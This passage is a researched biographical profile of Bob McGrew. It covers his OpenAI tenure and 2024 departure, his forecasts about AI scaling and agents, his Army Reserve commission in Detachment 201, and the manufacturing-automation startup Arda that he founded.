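The last refounding, ChatGPT, was partly an accident. In November 2022 OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 and was waiting until it had a chatbot good enough for daily use. McGrew and his colleagues didn't think ChatGPT was quite there, but Schulman, who led the team, wanted to release it anyway and learn from outside users. McGrew remembers thinking that a thousand users would be a success. There was no waiting list, and OpenAI soon had to lend the service computers meant for research. Some colleagues expected the excitement to fade, as it had with DALL-E 2. McGrew says he was sure ChatGPT would last and would matter more than selling other companies access to OpenAI's models, though he clearly hadn't expected anything like this response before the launch.

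Little is documented about McGrew's part in the crisis of November 2023, when the board fired Altman and he returned within days. Sutskever had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo against Altman. In October 2025, he agreed under questioning that the memo suggested talking to McGrew, among others, but said he didn't know whether anyone had (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). Sutskever presumably thought McGrew knew something useful, but that doesn't mean McGrew agreed with him.

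### The departure

On the morning of 25 September 2024, Murati told Altman that she was leaving. She then announced it publicly, writing that she wanted time for her "own exploration". Shortly after 5 p.m. Pacific time, according to Business Insider's *Read the note CEO Sam Altman sent to OpenAI staff*, Altman posted a message saying that McGrew and Zoph were leaving too. McGrew and Zoph also published their own notes that day.

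McGrew's farewell message was short and warm. He listed what the research team had done, from its early reinforcement learning work to ChatGPT, and said it was time to take a break. He wrote that there was "no better capstone" to his work than o1, and promised to stay for two months to help his successors.

Altman wrote that the three had decided to leave "independently of each other and amicably", and that the timing of Murati's decision made it sensible to announce everything at once. He admitted that the change was abrupt. He also wrote that the new arrangement had been the long-term plan for succeeding McGrew "someday", but was happening "sooner than we thought".

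McGrew explained his departure more fully to Redpoint in December. He said he had been at OpenAI for eight years, counting his part-time start, and felt he had done most of what he came to do. He described a research programme that began with pre-training, moved to models that handle several kinds of data and then to reasoning, and was completed by o1-preview. He said it was no coincidence that he resigned just after that model's release, and that the job was tough. This fits Altman's account if o1 explains why McGrew chose to leave and Murati's resignation explains why the news came out that Wednesday.

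O'Brien (2024), in *OpenAI Chief Technology Officer Mira Murati and 2 other execs are leaving*, reported the departures alongside the year's earlier exits. Sutskever had left in May. Jan Leike, who led a safety team with him, resigned days later and complained that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". In August Schulman went to Anthropic and Brockman began a sabbatical. According to a second article in Fortune (2024), only two of 11 co-founders still worked at OpenAI full-time. Neowin counted three of 13, presumably because it included Brockman.

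There's no direct evidence that McGrew left in protest, although the restructuring was also under way. Leike's stated reason for leaving was a criticism, while McGrew gave much the same friendly reason in September and again in December, after he had gone. Departing executives tend to be polite, so his silence about the restructuring doesn't prove that he was happy with it. But a run of resignations isn't evidence of a shared motive, and o1 alone would be reason enough for him to leave.

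Mark Chen, the first author of the Codex paper, took over the department as senior vice president, working with Pachocki, the chief scientist. Chen had been head of frontiers research, according to Maginative's *Two more executives depart OpenAI*. McGrew remained chief research officer until November, according to Redpoint's description of the interview, Unsupervised Learning's *Ep 51* (2024). Chen didn't get that title until March 2025, as BNN Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI expands COO's role as Altman focuses on research and products* (2025).

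## Advice, Army service, Arda and public views, since late 2024

In the months after he left OpenAI, McGrew gave several long interviews about where AI was heading. He told Redpoint in December 2024 that he found the idea of AGI hard to make sense of because he expected no clear moment when it would arrive. He thought people would automate one thing after another, and it would all come to feel ordinary. According to Wallstreetcn, he pictured everyone riding to the office in self-driving cars and commanding an army of AIs, but still having an idiot for a boss and finding it a bit boring.

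McGrew told Tan in January 2025 that people in 2018 thought AGI meant a model that could hold a conversation, look at things, write code and draw pictures, and that they expected it to put everyone out of work. Models had been able to do all this for years, but the jobs were still there. He called this "a really deep mystery", according to VoiceTube's captions of the interview. He had already offered Redpoint a partial explanation, saying that AI automates single tasks, while most jobs combine many tasks, including some that nobody can automate yet.

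### Three ideas until 2035

McGrew made a much bolder prediction about how AI gets built. He told Sequoia Capital in June 2025 that someone looking back from 2035 would find only three fundamental ideas behind machine intelligence: the transformer, scaling up pre-training, and teaching models to reason. The transformer is the network design used in the GPT series, which relates each word in a passage to the words around it. McGrew expected models to handle more kinds of data and thought refining the three ideas would be extremely hard, but he didn't expect any new fundamental ideas. He said he thought he was right but "kind of" hoped he was wrong.

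He had been moving towards this view for months. In December 2024, according to *Lessons from Bob McGrew*, he argued that reasoning may be the last basic ingredient of human-level AI. In January he told Tan that researchers had "cracked" reasoning and that language models were now in "the pure scaling regime".

His main argument is that OpenAI's 2020 roadmap held for the next five years, but that is only one successful forecast. The three fundamental ideas also arrived within about four years. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI's work on reasoning started properly in 2021. McGrew is predicting that the field will produce no others in the next fourteen years, even with far more people and money devoted to the search.

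Aakanksha Chowdhery, who led pre-training for Google's PaLM and early Gemini models, disagrees with him about how much is settled. In The TWIML AI Podcast's *Rethinking Pre-Training for Agentic AI with Aakanksha Chowdhery* (2025), she argues that researchers must rethink pre-training because learning to predict the next small piece of text prepares a model poorly for work that takes many steps. She wants changes to the training data, the training objective and attention, the part of a transformer that relates words to one another.

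McGrew could accept some of this. He told Sequoia Capital that the main use of pre-training in 2025 was to improve architectures, so he would probably count a better form of attention as a refinement. A different training goal would be harder for him to count as one, since he uses "pre-training" to mean predicting the next word. But he never said how big a change has to be before it counts as new, which makes his forecast hard to prove wrong. Continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its training ends, would be a good test. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed discuss the problem in an episode of Sequoia Capital's podcast called "Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again".

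Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, agrees with McGrew. In Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he says OpenAI has settled the debate about how far text models can go, and that "it is going to go to AGI". Brockman knows the unreleased models, but he also runs the building programme that depends on his claim being true.

### What each step costs

McGrew told Sequoia Capital that a model's intelligence is "log linear" in the computing power used to train it. This means that each equal gain in intelligence requires multiplying the computing power by the same factor. If that factor were ten and the first model cost $10 million to train, the next would cost about $100 million.

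| Gains over the first model | Computing power | Cost of training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | $10 million |
| 1 | 10× | $100 million |
| 2 | 100× | $1 billion |
| 3 | 1,000× | $10 billion |

The first gain adds $90 million to the cost and the third adds $9 billion, although both improve the model by the same amount. The prices are made up, and in practice better algorithms and cheaper chips reduce the cost. McGrew argues that pre-training has diminishing returns even when it works perfectly. He also told Tan that there was "a data wall", because the labs were running short of new text to train on.

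A small gain can matter a great deal if it makes a model good enough for real work, which is how McGrew explained the sudden success of AI coding. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had committed about $1.4 trillion to 30 gigawatts of computing capacity while reportedly taking in about $13 billion a year. This commitment is evidence that OpenAI expects scaling to produce gains worth the money, but it doesn't show that OpenAI is right.

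He had a similar rule of thumb for reliability. Going from 90% to 99% takes about ten times the computing power, and going from 99% to 99.9% takes ten times more again. He told Redpoint that each step was a year or two of work. For agents, the extra nines matter because errors add up. If a task has 20 steps and the agent must get every one right, then:

- at 90% per step, it finishes about 12% of the time;
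- at 99%, about 82%;
- at 99.9%, about 98%.

This assumes that the errors are independent. McGrew told Tan that labs could now get each tenfold increase from longer reasoning as well as from bigger models.

### How his forecasts have done

In June 2025, McGrew told Sequoia Capital that 2025 would be "the year of reasoning". o3 was already out by then, but he had told Redpoint much the same before the year began. He was right. In December 2025 The TWIML AI Podcast described an industry that had focused largely on improving reasoning. McGrew also expected progress to slow as the easy improvements ran out. There is little sign of a slowdown in Big Technology's interview with Brockman, who says OpenAI already sees how to get to much better models within the year.

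McGrew's more original forecast was that competition would push the price of AI agents down to little more than the cost of computing. Human lawyers are expensive because few people have the training, but once one AI lawyer exists, the supply is in effect unlimited. Start-ups hoping to charge a lawyer's rates for an AI lawyer would therefore undercut each other. If a contract costs $2 in computing and a human would charge $2,000, the first start-up might ask for $1,000 and a rival using the same underlying model $500, and so on until the price is a little above $2. McGrew thought this would be good for everyone except the start-ups, which could escape it only with the usual defences of network effects, a trusted brand or economies of scale.

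The argument is sound as far as it goes, and one of its assumptions has held up. McGrew told Redpoint that text of GPT-3's quality already cost a hundredth of what it did when GPT-3 came out. But cheaper text doesn't mean that an agent able to do a lawyer's work will be cheap. His advice about forward deployed engineers also weighs against the argument, since companies that use them charge for solving the customer's problem. The two ideas are compatible if knowledge of the customer's business, rather than the agent, stays scarce. McGrew made this point to Sequoia Capital, using the example of Distyl, a company he advises and has invested in. Arda, the company he later founded, hasn't disclosed its prices, so it doesn't yet provide evidence either way.

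For the next year or two, he expected AI agents to work in the background on coding jobs with a clear outcome, such as fixing a bug or translating an old COBOL program into Python. He expected product managers to make prototypes with AI, which professional engineers would then throw away and rebuild. He said code that nobody understands is a liability, so people would still have to design the system, understand it at a high level and break the work into pieces when it got too complicated for the AI. When asked what would happen beyond that period, he said he didn't know.

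The part about agents has clearly come true. By October 2026 they were so familiar that McGrew described Arda's product by comparing it to Claude and Cursor. The evidence for the part about people is less clear. The demand for forward deployed engineers at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that even companies with some of the best coding models still want people to work out what customers need. It doesn't show that a person still has to understand the code, which was the more specific claim, and McGrew's two years run until June 2027.

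One of his less noticed forecasts went badly. In December 2024 he told Redpoint that competitors would struggle to match the combination of quality and a huge customer base that Sora, OpenAI's new video generator, had. OpenAI has since abandoned video generation, according to Big Technology.

### Safety, security and loss of skills

McGrew has said little in public about catastrophic risk, such as people losing control of an AI system. He came closest in the interview with Tan, when he recalled that people in 2018 had expected "game over for humanity" and said it wasn't happening, though he was talking mainly about jobs. VoiceTube's captions don't identify the speakers, but McGrew seems to be the one who then calls himself "very much an optimist about humanity" and compares the present to the 1880s, when farmers couldn't have guessed what their grandchildren would do for a living. He thought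 the jobs of the future would be lone genius and manager, with the manager running a company made up mostly of AI.

McGrew came closest to discussing alignment, the problem of getting an AI to behave as people intend, when he talked about post-training. He told Sequoia Capital that intelligence is a "thin" problem, because a model that gets better at maths also gets better at legal reasoning. Personality, he said, is a "thick" problem. Somebody has to think hard about how an agent should act, and turning that description into behaviour is a very hard research problem. He named Joanne Jang at OpenAI and Amanda Askell at Anthropic as good at working out how an agent should act, and saw them as experts on human nature more than research practitioners. He was talking about making a model appealing, though, and an appealing model could still be unsafe.

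Most of his other remarks concern everyday harm:

- An agent that acts for someone can buy the wrong thing or send out a bad press release, so it has to be more reliable than a chatbot.
- A model trained on one customer's data may leak it to the next.
- AI makes hacking easier and faster, so defenders need agents too. He recommended Outtake, a security company that OpenAI used and that he has invested in.
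- He was pessimistic about robots in the home, because a robot arm can kill you or, worse, your children.

Lonsdale interviewed McGrew in 2023 on topics that included political and other biases in ChatGPT, but bias isn't a theme of McGrew's later interviews with Tan and Sequoia Capital.

He spoke in most detail about loss of skills, and his evidence was his eight-year-old son, who used to test OpenAI's models before their release. The boy decided to collect coins, picked out every coin in the house from before 1970, and questioned ChatGPT about each one until he knew enough to surprise the staff of a coin shop. McGrew took this as a sign that people want AI to make them experts at what they enjoy and to do the boring parts for them. But he doesn't let his son use ChatGPT to write code, or his other children use it for schoolwork, because he wants them to learn the basics first. One enthusiastic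 child whose father led research at OpenAI is weak evidence, and McGrew's own rules suggest that he doesn't think children will avoid the problem without help.

### Thinking Machines Lab and the Army

In spring 2025 McGrew became an adviser to Thinking Machines Lab, the AI company that Murati founded after leaving OpenAI. The U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026) still listed him as an adviser on 10 June 2026. That's good evidence that he held the role for at least a year, although official biographies can be out of date.

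On 13 June 2025 the Army swore McGrew in as a lieutenant colonel in the Army Reserve, along with Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Shyam Sankar of Palantir, whom McGrew credits with seeing the value of forward deployed engineers. According to the U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025), the four were to serve part-time as senior advisers and help the Army adopt commercial technology faster. Their unit, Detachment 201, is named after the code a web server sends when it has created something new. Members work about 120 hours a year and may not share information with their civilian employers, according to The Blaze, relaying a Wall Street Journal report.

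Critics objected at once. Military.com's *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves from DoD* (2025) reported that the men's companies were doing or seeking business with the Pentagon. OpenAI had just announced a $200 million defence contract, and Palantir had a $759 million Army contract. The reporter spoke to nearly two dozen officials, analysts and congressional aides, who strongly supported bringing technical talent into uniform, but nearly all of them thought the Army had handled the launch badly. On 1 July the Democracy Defenders Fund, a political action committee, asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate all four appointments, MeriTalk reported.

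The Army first answered that the officers were "not making acquisition decisions". According to The Week's *Army commissions tech execs as officer recruits*, another spokesman said there was "plenty of precedent", although the Army used to do this only in wartime. The Army's answer was firmer by June 2026, when a spokesman said in DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026) that members must disclose their finances and stay out of any matter affecting their financial interests, that lawyers review each task, and that the law bars members from choosing vendors. The Next Web reported that critics were not reassured.

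Both sides can be right, because the Army can keep an officer out of decisions about his own company while that company still sells to the Pentagon and employs an executive who now knows the generals. In 2025 this complaint applied less to McGrew than to the other officers, since he had left OpenAI and held only an advisory post.

The concern about conflicts of interest applies more to McGrew now. The Army's technology chief told DefenseScoop that the first four officers, including McGrew, had among other things helped identify critical munitions supply chains to shorten manufacturing times. McGrew's new company, Arda, sells software that speeds up manufacturing, and its first customer is Anduril, a defence contractor. The Army hasn't said which officers worked on munitions, and there's no evidence that McGrew broke any rule. But reviewing each task for conflicts is useful only if the review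 takes account of Arda.

### Arda

McGrew told Sequoia Capital in June 2025 that it was a good time to start a robotics company, preferably one that didn't compete with Physical Intelligence. He started Arda that year. The company is beginning with manual assembly lines, and its customers are manufacturing engineers, who turn a finished design into a process that a factory can carry out. *OpenAI’s former research chief launches Arda at a $1.5bn valuation* (Dina, 2026) and *Arda Raises $232M to Make Factories Reconfigure at Software Speed* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) describe how Arda's agent turns designs into these processes.

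1. It reads the product's CAD files, which are computer drawings of the parts, along with other design documents and requirements.
2. It builds a single model of the product and its parts.
3. It works out the order of assembly and chooses the tools, the quality checks and the fixtures that hold parts in place.
4. It lays out the stations and writes illustrated instructions for the workers.
5. Engineers review the plan and correct it.

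If a drone's designer replaces four screws with a clip, an engineer would normally have to find every instruction that mentions the screws, remove the screwdriver and the tightness check, and perhaps give the worker at that station another task. Arda's agent can revise the plan from the new files, and the engineer checks the result.

Automating one assembly station with robots takes three to six months and costs nearly $1 million, according to Nexithon Technologies. The product may change before the station is ready, and a person can learn the new step in a day. As its next step, Arda is therefore building agents that program robots to carry out its assembly plans, station by station. It wants to update an automated line within days of a design change, but the system is still a prototype. McGrew's stated ambition is "a fully automated version of Shenzhen in West Texas".

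News of Arda first came out on 4 March 2026, in a report listed in PYMNTS's *Arda news and trends* (2026). Slashdot's *OpenAI's Former Research Chief Raises $70M to Automate Manufacturing With AI* (2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that Arda was raising $70 million at a valuation of $700 million. The Journal's sources also described a model that would learn from video of factory floors and help train robots. When Arda launched publicly on 20 October, it announced $232 million in total funding: a $72 million seed round, presumably the one reported in March, and $160 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion. The smaller investors included 8VC, the firm of McGrew's old friend Lonsdale.

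The only performance figures come from Anduril, which says that basic work instructions that used to take 10 hours now take 15 minutes, and that more complex engineering jobs that took up to 30 hours now take about two and a half. Matt Grimm, its chief operating officer, said that "we would be behind on our production goals without it", as Dina reported. These are large savings, and Anduril uses the software to plan real production. But Anduril is also Arda's design partner, and Arda spent a year fitting the product to its needs, so other factories may not gain as much.

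Nexithon Technologies adds that the figures cover single tasks. They don't show that Anduril makes more products or makes them more cheaply. Output and cost also depend on how long engineers spend checking the plans and how often they must redo them. Arda hasn't disclosed how many customers use the software or when it expects to have a reconfigurable robot line working. It appears to have made no major announcement between the launch and early December 2026.
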